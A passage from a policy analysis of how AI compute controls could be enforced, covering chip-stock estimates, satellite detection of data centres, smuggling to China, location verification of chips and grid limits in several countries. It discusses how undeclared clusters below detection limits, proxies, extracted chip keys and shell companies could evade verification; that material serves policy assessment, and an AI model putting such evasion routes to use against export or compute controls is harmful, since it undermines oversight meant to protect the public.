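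Data-centre capacity is closer to a service. An hour of computing can't be stored, so inspectors can't count a stock of it. Priority orders fit it reasonably well, though, because an owner can serve one customer before another. Ansari describes a parallel between companies that rent out computing and banks, which must identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Countries coordinate those banking rules through the Financial Action Task Force, whose members review each other's compliance without a formal treaty. The parallel fails for a company that owns its chips, because there is no intermediary like a bank between the company and the computing.

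None of the four systems suits model weights. Someone who steals a nuclear weapon design still needs uranium or plutonium, and a chemist with a recipe still needs the ingredients, but someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it. Ansari notes that a frontier model's size may make an unauthorised transfer easier to spot than the theft of a small file. Size helps with detection only while the file is still on the developer's network.

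## Whether existing chips and data centres can be found

Nuclear inspectors start with each state's declaration of what it holds. But no treaty requires countries to declare their AI chips, so researchers have to estimate the world total. Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, bases its estimate mostly on chip companies' accounts.

### Counting chips from company accounts

Nvidia publishes its revenue but doesn't consistently break it down by chip, so Epoch AI estimates how many of each chip the company has sold. Epoch's *Methodology* for chip sales starts from Nvidia's revenue for computing hardware, which was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. It divides that among chip models, using Nvidia's remarks to investors, and then divides each amount by the chip's estimated price. Epoch's *AI Chip Sales* adds estimates for Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. In most of them the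 top of the 90 per cent confidence interval is about twice the bottom. Epoch is most confident in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia has disclosed some totals, and least confident in its Amazon figures. It doesn't subtract retired chips, but most of the world's stock is so new that this probably makes little difference.

Epoch AI then assigns the chips to owners. Nvidia has said that its five largest customers provide slightly over half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated most of these customers' individual shares. Epoch adjusts these estimates, as its ownership *Methodology* explains. Analysts attributed about 11 per cent of Nvidia's 2024 data-centre revenue to Meta. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a falling part of Meta's capital spending. Epoch thought this unlikely during a boom in AI investment, so it raised its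 estimate of Meta's share to about 13 per cent.

Koopmanschap and Barten take a world total of 20.2 million frontier AI chips from Epoch's work. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of these, or 78 per cent, to a named company. Chinese customers had bought another 1.12 million, and other owners held the remaining 3.36 million. Koopmanschap and Barten call these units chips, but they appear to be H100-equivalents. Epoch AI puts Google's stock at around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's total, which implies a total near 20 million. Chip Briefing's *Weekly* puts the Chinese stock at the end of 2025 at 1.16 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.12 million above. Inspectors would have to count physical chips and would get a different number.

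The total is also out of date. In the last quarter of 2025 the leading designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents. Three more quarters at that rate would have brought the stock to nearly 34 million by the end of September 2026.

Most of the 3.36 million in other hands are probably not secret. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, government-backed projects, ordinary businesses and scientific laboratories among the owners. Smugglers may have taken some of the chips to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is high. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of training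 runs the size of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at once.

Knowing who owns chips doesn't reveal where they are. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns chips to companies, not countries, and American cloud companies often build data centres abroad.

### Finding the buildings

Epoch AI usually starts its search for data centres with news, company announcements or social media, according to the *Methodology* for its data-centre database. For example, after the *New York Times* reported that Amazon was building in Mississippi, Epoch's researchers searched satellite images of Madison County for freshly cleared land and found large buildings on it. They confirmed that the buildings were Amazon's by comparing them with a known Amazon site in Indiana.

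Three features outside the building help to tell an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. From above, the cooling equipment looks like rows of boxes with fans on top. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in a line beside the building, and a substation connects the site to the grid. The generators pollute the air, so their owner normally needs a permit. The permit application gives the capacity of each generator and often the site's address, owner and building plans.

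The cooling equipment also gives an idea of how much computing goes on inside, since it has to remove the heat that the chips produce. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. From these it estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the site gave the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons a minute, and by industry convention every 3 gallons a minute carry away 4,396 watts:

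- 144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 ≈ 211.7 million watts, or 211.7 megawatts

The method goes wrong if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch once mistook the condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Some sites also lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard data centre can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips but has no obvious fans outside. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips produce more heat in the same space.

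Koopmanschap and Barten report that the sites Epoch AI had identified held 15 per cent of the world's AI chips, a figure that dates from November 2025, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Epoch had raised its estimate to 44 per cent, across 86 sites, by mid-September 2026, and to 46 per cent by 3 December, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Its database now covers 99 sites with 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing. Coverage tripled in about a year while the world's stock of chips was growing fast, so much of the earlier gap must have come from limited searching rather than secrecy. Many of the sites still missing are probably smaller than 100 megawatts or outside the United States, where Epoch has searched less and often has fewer permits to read.

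### Smaller sites

Koopmanschap and Barten examine how the signs of a data centre weaken as it shrinks, counting about a kilowatt of power for each H100-equivalent. The table combines their findings with Epoch's for the largest size:

| H100-equivalents | Power | Construction | Cooling | Others with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large cleared site | Many large units around the building or on its roof | Large cryptocurrency mines |
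| 10,000 | 10 MW | About 2,000 square metres | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Hundreds of data centres, smelters, paper mills |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Small or mid-sized commercial building | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, cold stores |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 12-metre container | Ordinary air conditioning | Millions of businesses |

The largest data centres can be found using open sources, even in China. Epoch, for example, estimated that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, or at most about 100,000 H100-equivalents.

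A site of 10,000 H100-equivalents still looks unusual from above, because it has a row of cooling towers beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A site of 1,000 would probably use air-cooled chillers, which many hospitals and supermarkets also have. For a site of 100, it would be enough to use packaged air conditioners of a kind found on 43 per cent of US commercial buildings.

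Electricity use becomes less informative in the same way. A data centre draws a nearly constant load, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But many factories also run around the clock, and Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. A utility could list customers worth checking, but couldn't tell from the load alone which of them were training AI.

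A megawatt also doesn't always mean the same amount of computing. Using Epoch's allowances for servers and networking, a 10-megawatt site could hold either of these:

- 10,000 kW ÷ 1.45 kW per H100 ≈ 6,900 H100s
- 10,000 kW ÷ 1.74 kW per B200 ≈ 5,700 B200s, equivalent to about 13,200 H100s

As chips become more efficient, an owner can therefore fit more computing into a site too small for satellites to pick out.

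The 10-megawatt limit comes from Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025). Clymer tested the classifier on a sample of known sites, and it found every site above 10 megawatts but missed all four below that size. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, and the smallest was a university cluster.

Four sites are too few to show how well the method works on small data centres. A classifier that could find half of all small sites would still miss all four about 6 per cent of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites Clymer tested, which makes the perfect score above 10 megawatts hard to judge. They acknowledge that their limit is based on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

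All these methods become less reliable if an owner deliberately hides a site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites even as large as 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one that large would be difficult to conceal.

### What a cluster below the limit could train

Suppose that a cluster of 10,000 H100s goes unnoticed. At the training speed behind the earlier figure of 3,250 chips for a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP, it could perform:

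- 10,000 × 3.08 × 10^21 ≈ 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days
- 10,000 × 1.25 × 10^22 ≈ 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in a year

Searching for buildings would therefore work fairly well for enforcing a ban at 10^27 FLOP, the level Aguirre and Miotti's group propose. The hidden cluster would need about eight years to reach it, or a little over three at the faster speed MIRI's team assumes. A developer who wanted to get there sooner would need a larger, more visible site. A ban at 10^26 FLOP would be much harder to enforce this way, since the cluster could reach it in under ten months.

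The method fails at lower thresholds. The 3,250 chips for a training run of 10^25 FLOP need only a few megawatts, and the 325 for a run at MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP need a tenth of that. A government that wanted to enforce such a low limit would have to track chips from the factory and get owners to declare the chips they already had.

The problem will probably get worse as better training methods make lower thresholds necessary. Developers are also finding ways to train over slower connections, which would let them spread a run across several small sites.

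The US limit on remote access, about 758 H100s, is too low to enforce with satellite imagery. It applies to Chinese customers of data centres that may already be publicly known. To enforce it, BIS needs to know who is renting the chips, which satellite images can't show.

### What owners and governments disclose

Chip counts already rely on company accounts, but those accounts reveal much less about who uses the chips and for what. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI is the only frontier developer to have disclosed its power capacity over several years, reporting 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, a paper from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, checks developers' own documentation for the hardware used to train the site's 4,000 most-downloaded models. It notes that DeepSeek has reportedly trained on Huawei's chips but has not said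 so in its technical reports.

Electric utilities can help find data centres because they know where the large loads are. The American grid operator MISO reported requests for new connections in 2024, many of them from large data centres, and Epoch uses such reports in its research. But an outside inspector would need the utility's cooperation to see individual customers' records, and a government breaking a treaty would be unlikely to allow that.

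Employees might also report an undeclared site. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would protect whistleblowers. Whistleblowers, too, are more likely to expose large sites, because those employ more people.

Malaysia wants to legally require disclosure of chip imports and electricity use. On 12 November 2026, its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the government also wanted to know who ran each data centre and which large cloud companies were behind it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). By then, Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 were operating.

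The duty is not yet in force. The Digital Ministry expects to introduce a data-centre bill in Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb* (2026). Johari has since said that operators will have to declare only processors covered by US export controls, so the reports won't give a full count of the country's chips. Malaysia has had special rules on US-made AI chips since July 2025, but these govern chips that leave or pass through the country.

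The planned reports may also be hard to check. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* notes that chips don't always draw their rated power and that owners may install them long after importing them. A mismatch between imports and electricity use could therefore have an innocent explanation. Inspectors could find out by visiting data centres and checking serial numbers, but Johari didn't say whether the law would provide for either.

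On 1 December he told Parliament that the government did not know who was importing the chips. He had asked the US government for a list of buyers, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Epoch's public database already included two large Malaysian sites, so in this case data centres were easier to find than the owners of the chips in them.

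Some operators only rent out space and power for their customers' servers, and Royce Tan, an analyst at the Malaysian firm MBSB Research, told *The Star* that these operators may have little idea who ultimately uses the chips. Most had also signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. The monthly reports that BIS now requires on exempt shipments to American-owned sites should soon give the US government at least part of the list that Johari wants.

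## Whether chips can be followed after they are sold

An export licence names a buyer and a destination, but the buyer can ship the chips elsewhere after delivery. Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so researchers estimate the number from trade records, court cases and press reports, and their estimates differ widely.

### How many chips have reached China

The most often quoted estimate of advanced chips smuggled into China in 2024 is 140,000, from the Center for a New American Security. Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, equates that to about 6 per cent of China's capacity for running models and 10 per cent of its capacity for training them. Higher estimates raise those shares to 30 and 40 per cent. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* mentions an estimate of tens of thousands to one million chips, depending on the model's assumptions.

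Estimates that include 2025 are higher. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites one of more than 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025 together. Epoch AI's range for the total by the end of 2025, which A Plebe's Site's *Chip Smuggling* (2026) relays, is 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies had about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at that time. If that figure leaves out smuggled chips, as Epoch's ownership data do, the smuggled share of China's total would be between:

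- 290,000 ÷ (1,160,000 + 290,000) = 20 per cent
- 1,600,000 ÷ (1,160,000 + 1,600,000) ≈ 58 per cent

This agrees with Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*, which gives Epoch's estimate as around a third and possibly most. If the share is around a third, smuggling is a useful supplement for Chinese developers, but if it is most, smuggling is their main source of chips and the ban on direct sales has mostly changed how chips reach them.

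A *Financial Times* investigation found that $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months of 2025, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. At about $31,000 for an H100, that would be 32,000 chips, or 128,000 a year. The true number was probably lower, because newer chips cost more and smugglers add a mark-up, but it is of the same order of magnitude as the 2024 estimate.

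The shipments that investigators have documented add up to much less. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that analyses trade records, confirms that restricted Nvidia chips still reach China. But the shipments it traced through South-East Asia and India between 2022 and 2025 were worth only $13.4 million, Tom's Hardware notes, enough for about 430 H100s. C4ADS counted only shipments whose records named the chip, so it must have missed many others.

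Criminal cases involve larger sums. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that by December 2025 US prosecutors had charged smuggling rings with trying to send more than $160 million of Nvidia processors to China. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 the authorities arrested a man whom they accuse of sending China more than $300 million of servers under paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. If all the money in both cases had been spent on H100s, it would have bought about 15,000 chips, or 3 per cent of the 450,000 estimate. Either the police catch very little of the trade or the estimates are too high, and the public evidence doesn't show which.

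Large chip imports by Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia are another possible sign that chips are being sent on to China. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, argues in ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* that demand shifted to these countries from China. But data centres that lawfully rented chips to Chinese customers would also have raised imports, so the totals don't show how many chips were sent on.

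### The Megaspeed investigation

The case of Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer in Singapore, is much larger. Its sister company in Malaysia bought at least $4.8 billion of equipment containing Nvidia technology between June 2024 and February 2026, according to trade records obtained by the *New York Times* and cited in Hindustan Times' *Nvidia business partner Megaspeed denies ‘illegal transfer of AI chips’ to China*. El Español, citing Reuters, reports an unproven allegation that a former Megaspeed executive helped at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips reach Chinese companies.

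Megaspeed denies any illegal transfer. In December 2025 it said BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had carried out several on-site inspections and reviews over six months and found no evidence of violations. Nvidia says it "thoroughly investigated and debunked" the claims of diversion, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026).

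The US investigation of Megaspeed is still open. According to China Money Network, the Commerce Department began it in late 2024 and later handed it to the Justice Department. The two departments have confirmed an in-person check in Singapore in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Singapore is separately investigating the company for corporate fraud and misleading its suppliers.

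CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that Megaspeed hired an American law firm in November 2026 to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips. Two years into the case, the location of the chips was still in dispute, even though Megaspeed was a known customer and three organisations had inspected its sites.

Nvidia has changed its account of chip diversion. Transformer reports that Jensen Huang said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". By 3 December 2026, according to headlines carried by CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), he had acknowledged that some chips had gone to China.

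### Inspections and owners' statements

An official who wants to know where a chip is can go and look, ask the owner, or send the chip a signal.

Inspection gives the strongest evidence for the day of the visit, and an inspector doesn't have to see every chip. Suppose a data centre should hold 10,000 chips and 500 of them, or 5 per cent, have gone. The inspector picks serial numbers at random and asks to see those chips. The chance of finding at least one missing is:

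- after 59 picks: 1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 95 per cent
- after 59 picks, if only 100 chips have gone: 1 − 0.99^59 ≈ 45 per cent

In the second case, the inspector would need 299 picks to reach 95 per cent, which would still take only a few days. But the inspector also needs a list of the serial numbers that should be there. Without one, the inspector sees only the chips the owner chooses to show. Reading the identity electronically from the chip is also safer than trusting a label.

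BIS has few people to check on chips after they are sold. In August 2025 it had one export-control officer for all of South-East Asia, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. If each visit took a week, that officer would need more than a year to get to all 55 data-centre projects operating in Malaysia. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, found in July 2026 that a small budget and outdated technology were still holding the agency back.

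Statements from owners cost almost nothing to collect and cover every site at once. A company that signs a false statement commits a further offence, which prosecutors can charge. But a shell company set up to move one shipment may no longer exist by the time anyone checks its statement.

### Timing a reply from the chip

The third method uses the time a signal takes to travel. Trusted computers at known locations, called landmark servers, each send the chip a message. The chip signs its reply with a secret key that the manufacturer installed, and the server checks the signature and measures the delay. If each message contains a new random number, nobody can record a reply in advance.

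Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a reply comes back after 10 milliseconds:

- 10 ÷ 2 = 5 milliseconds each way
- 5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometres at most

The chip could be much closer to the server than the distance calculated from the reply time, because the signal may have taken an indirect route or waited in a queue. Each extra millisecond of waiting or signing adds 100 kilometres to the radius of the area where the chip could be. Servers can reduce this error by sending many messages and keeping the fastest reply. Using several servers at known locations narrows the area further, since the chip must lie where all their circles overlap.

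Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so the round trip between a Singapore landmark and a chip in Shenzhen would take at least 26 milliseconds over fibre. A reply in 5 milliseconds would show that the chip was not in Shenzhen. A reply in 40 milliseconds would not show whether it was, because a slow network in Malaysia could produce the same delay. Radio links can carry signals 50% faster than fibre, so a cautious regulator would use 300 kilometres per millisecond, which lowers the minimum for Shenzhen to about 17 milliseconds.

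In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025) objects that an owner could send the messages through a proxy, a computer that passes them on. This would defeat a system that relied on internet addresses, but in one that timed the messages, a proxy would only add delay. *Incentivizing Geographic Diversity for Decentralized Systems* makes the general point that a device can pretend to be farther from a server than it is, but never closer.

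Signals from satellite positioning systems such as GPS often can't get through the walls of a data centre, and cheats can imitate them. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* rates delay measurements as less precise than GPS but harder to falsify.

Location checks need to be more precise for data centres closer to China. The CAIS Action Fund, a campaign group that supports tracking, wants to check that a chip stays within a 50-mile (80-kilometre) radius. At the speed of signals in optical fibre, the chip's reply would have to arrive within 0.8 milliseconds, including the time to sign it, so the landmark server would have to be very close to the data centre. A radius of several hundred kilometres is easier to achieve and would be enough for a site in Malaysia, but not for one in Hanoi, which is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border.

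The method's main technical weakness is that someone with physical access to a chip might extract its secret key, and a device in the approved country could then answer in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying each processor by small differences in its hardware. They recognised up to 100 per cent of the processors in small tests, but an export system would have to tell millions apart.

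### When a chip doesn't answer

A chip can reply only if it has power and a connection to the landmarks. A chip that does not reply may be in China, but it may also be in a warehouse, under repair or on a network that its owner keeps offline for security.

Suppose a country has 100,000 registered chips and 1 per cent are out of service at any time. On an ordinary day, 1,000 chips would not be reporting, and a stolen shipment of that size would only double the number. The pattern would be more useful than the total, because failures are usually scattered, while the chips in a diverted shipment would all stop reporting at once and never resume. Officials would know from this pattern where to look, but would still have to send someone to check.

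A prompt reply doesn't identify the person using the chip, either. The Atlantic Council, which supports tracking, accepts that officials would also need to examine who owns a data centre and how well it controls access. ChinaTalk estimates that chips rented abroad supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power, and all of them could pass a location check.

### What a registry adds

A chip registry would record each chip's serial number, owner and approved site, along with every later sale or move. IAPS discusses a central registry as a complement to delay measurements. An official who receives no reply from a chip needs the registry to know that the chip should have answered, and can use it to find the last registered owner and ask what happened.

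A registry would also narrow the estimates of chip smuggling. The top of Epoch AI's current range is more than five times the bottom. If manufacturers registered every exported chip, researchers could subtract the chips whose locations inspectors or signals had confirmed, and the remainder would be the most that could have been diverted from the registered stock. BIS now receives monthly reports on some shipments to South-East Asia that could supply part of such a registry, but they cover only American-owned recipients.

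Tracking would do little about chips already smuggled, because their owners would not register them and could decline any software update that made a chip report its location.

### From the H100 demonstration to Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's H100 already has the function needed to sign replies. A small team built a working demonstration on H100s in a few weeks, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*. The demonstration's landmark servers ran on Google's ordinary cloud service, Transformer reports, so a regulator might be able to rent many of the servers it needs.

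Nvidia has since developed its own system, Fleet Intelligence. It announced the software in December 2025 as an option for customers who wanted to monitor their chips, and made it generally available in May 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the customer installs a program that sends data from the servers to an Nvidia cloud service. The data include power draw, temperature, configuration and network delay. The system uses the network delay to estimate where a chip is.

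On 30 November 2026 Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. Nvidia said the free tool would "help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). Customers can use it to show the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) which chips they hold and where, and Nvidia will also inspect sites after delivery.

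Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 processors, about as many as OpenAI's Abilene site added in one step in November. It works with three generations of chips: Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin. TecnoAndroid lists cryptographic proof of identity only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. The list of supported chips does not include the older A100, which C4ADS found among the diverted goods.

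Nvidia has not said when the duty begins or how an audit will confirm a chip's location, and TechRadar found no stated penalty for refusing. The duty applies to companies that present themselves as neoclouds, so a shell company that claimed to be something else might escape it. But customers who want to keep buying from Nvidia could be more concerned about losing supply than about a fine.

The Chinese government opposes tools for locating chips. Its cybersecurity regulator has questioned Nvidia about whether location features could give the United States a way into Chinese systems, which Nvidia denies. The concern may also put off buyers in other countries, although a chip's rough location is less sensitive than the power and temperature data that operators already record for each chip. The CAIS Action Fund points out that this data could reveal when a company is training a model.

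### Comparing the costs

Landmark servers are cheap beside the chips they would check. IAPS estimates, as cited by Transformer, put the cost of updating the chips' built-in software at under $1 million and the number of new landmarks at 100 to 500, each costing about $25,000 a year:

- 100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million a year
- 500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million a year

The higher figure is the price of about 400 H100s. It leaves out the staff needed to investigate chips that do not respond, who could easily cost more than the servers.

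*Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the methods in more detail and concludes that signals and physical inspections are the two best options. In a companion cost-benefit analysis, CSET finds signals more cost-effective than inspections and recommends using them together with a small number of inspections. The combination makes sense because signals can be used to monitor thousands of sites between visits, while an inspector can find out why a chip has stopped responding and check that the responses come from that chip and not another device.

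### The Chip Security Act

Congress is considering making such checks compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a matching bill in the House. The original version would have required exported AI chips to have a way of verifying their location within 180 days of the bill becoming law. It would also have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

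*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the revised version of the act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. This version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion, as far as practicable, using techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law. The requirement does not appear to cover chips that are already abroad and stay with the same owner.

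Commerce could choose among several mechanisms, including software, hardware and "periodic on-site audits". Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic visits need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them. This is a fair reading of the text, but Commerce could still require surprise visits in its rules. The CAIS Action Fund stresses that companies, not the government, would hold the location data, and that the act does not allow Commerce to require a kill switch.

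Congressman Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and co-sponsor of the act, disputes the Semiconductor Industry Association's phrase "potentially infeasible". He says Nvidia's representatives reacted in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an interview he gave to *MIT Technology Review*. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions.

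Foster has an interest in showing that his bill would work, but the H100 demonstration and Nvidia's own product support him on the basic point. The industry's doubts are more reasonable if "feasible" means working on millions of chips whose owners are trying to cheat, which nobody has shown. Critics of the first version also said that changes to a chip's design take two to three years, while IAPS thought a software update could take as little as six months because the keys are already in the chips.

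The act is set to be part of the annual defence bill, which had not passed by 4 December 2026. Eastland describes the requirement as a mechanism for "location tracking or inventory monitoring". If the final text still allows either, Commerce could accept audited stock lists and never require a chip to respond to a signal.

If the act passes in December 2026 with the committee's one-year limit, the duty might not begin until December 2027. At the late-2025 rate, the leading designers would ship another 18 million H100-equivalents in that time.

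## Whether data-centre capacity can be rationed

While Congress works on laws to track chips abroad, several governments have already limited where chips can run. Singapore, Ireland, the Netherlands and Texas all stopped or slowed new data centres at some point between 2019 and 2026. They did so to protect their electricity, land or water, not to slow AI. Their experience still shows how far a government could ration computing power by restricting construction and electricity, and where developers go when one government refuses them.

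### Four points of control

| Point of control | Who decides | How fast it acts | Can it tell AI from other uses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Grid operator, under a regulator's rules | A pause stops new sites at once but spares connected ones | Only if the application form asks |
| Planning permission | Local council, sometimes overruled by national government | Months or years before a site opens | Only from the developer's plans |
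| Power supply | Operator of the electricity or gas network | Within minutes, if the contract allows it | No |
| Rental contract | Owner of the chips, or a regulator acting through the owner | Within days | Partly, from the customer's pattern of use |

A new site normally needs both a grid connection and planning permission, so either authority can block it, but neither learns much about what the site computes. Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* explains that Texas's grid operator puts cryptocurrency mines and data centres in the same category, "large computational loads". Ireland treats data centres as a separate class of customer because their demand grows quickly, hardly varies through the day and clusters in a few places, according to Philip Lee's *Re balancing the digital bargain*. That description fits sites that store photographs as well as sites that train frontier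 models.

### Singapore's competition for megawatts

According to The Straits Times' *Four operators approved to expand data centres; 200MW of new capacity allocated*, Singapore imposed a moratorium on new data centres in 2019 because they were straining its energy and land. In July 2022 it invited companies to compete for a small amount of new capacity. A year later it awarded 80 megawatts to Equinix, Microsoft, the Chinese operator GDS, and a consortium of AirTrunk and ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

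A second competition opened in December 2025 with stricter terms. Applicants had to draw at least half their power from approved green sources and use no more than 1.25 watts in total for each watt that reached the computing equipment, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Second Data Centre Call For Application*. On 21 August 2026 the government provisionally gave 50 megawatts each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and ST Telemedia, chosen from more than 20 applicants. The Business Times' *Digital Realty, STT GDC among data centre operators awarded 50 MW* reports that the government will consider another round in 18 to 24 months.

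The judges gave credit for bringing advanced AI computing to Singapore, so this system did consider what the capacity was for. It favoured AI, but another government could use the same kind of competition to favour hospitals or banks. That government would need a way to check that the winners kept their promises after their data centres opened.

The two competitions released 280 megawatts in seven years, not much more than the 206 megawatts that OpenAI's Abilene site gained in a single step in November 2026. Much of the demand that Singapore turned away went across the strait to Johor in Malaysia, which had very few data centres in 2019 and now has one of the region's largest clusters. Cheap land and power would have attracted some of that building anyway. The move made chips harder to track, because Malaysia's government doesn't know who imports them.

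### Dublin's grid

In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), told grid operators to offer a data centre a connection only if the electricity system could cope with it. The CRU said a moratorium would be inappropriate, but William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections* argues that its criteria were so strict that they had nearly the same effect. Only one larger project went ahead under them, according to the consultancy DC Byte, cited in Computertrends' *Irsko se po čtyřleté pauze znovu otevírá pro výstavbu datových center*.

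Electricity use by Irish data centres nearly doubled anyway. Adding up the quarterly figures from CSO (2026), Ireland's statistics office, gives:

- 2021: 4,013 gigawatt-hours
- 2022: 5,274, up 31 per cent
- 2023: 6,339, up 20 per cent
- 2024: 6,974, up 10 per cent
- 2025: 7,662, up 10 per cent

Growth slowed only after about two years, probably because owners who already had connections kept filling their buildings with servers. The figures can't show how much of the slowdown came from the limits. A government that stopped new connections today should expect a similar delay before computing stopped growing.

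The CRU replaced these limits in December 2025. A data centre that wants 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 megawatts) or more must now build enough generating capacity to cover its whole demand, and can't draw more from the grid until that capacity is running. Within six years of opening, it must also get 80 per cent of its electricity from new Irish renewable projects, according to Mondaq's *Ireland’s Data Centre Connections*. The grid operators, EirGrid and ESB Networks, reject sites in areas that would need major new lines. This rules out much of Dublin, which had about 1,150 megawatts of data centres in mid-2025.

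Environmental groups have challenged the policy in court because they think it will lock in fossil fuels. Lawyers for the regulator, the CRU, told the High Court in November 2026 that its main job is to protect the electricity supply, according to The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026). If that is how the CRU sees its job, it would probably need a new law before it could refuse a connection because of what an AI model might do.

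#### A cap on sites already running

Ireland has also begun to limit existing data centres. When voltage dips briefly, most of them switch to their own backup power, and the sudden loss of demand can destabilise the grid. In September 2026 the CRU approved a rule requiring large sites to stay connected through these dips.

A data centre that can't comply may get up to 24 months to fix its equipment, but must then accept a cap on its average monthly power use. It may exceed the cap by 10 per cent in short peaks. Mondaq's *Energy Update* (2026) adds that EirGrid will check compliance from the site's electricity meter. A regulator can therefore limit the power use of a working data centre without entering it or touching the chips.

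A data centre under a power cap can still increase its computing capacity by switching to more efficient chips. Replacing H100s with B200s, for example, could almost double it.

### The Dutch limit on very large sites

The Netherlands used planning law to limit data centres. In 2019 Amsterdam and the neighbouring municipality of Haarlemmermeer stopped accepting new ones for about a year, then allowed them again with limits on power and location. In December 2021 the council of Zeewolde, a small town east of Amsterdam, approved a huge data centre for Meta. National politicians objected, opponents of the project won the local election in March 2022, and Meta gave up the plan that summer.

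The national government had meanwhile blocked new "hyperscale" sites for nine months from February 2022. It later made the restriction permanent, with exceptions for two areas in the north. The restriction covers sites that take up more than 10 hectares and need at least 70 megawatts.

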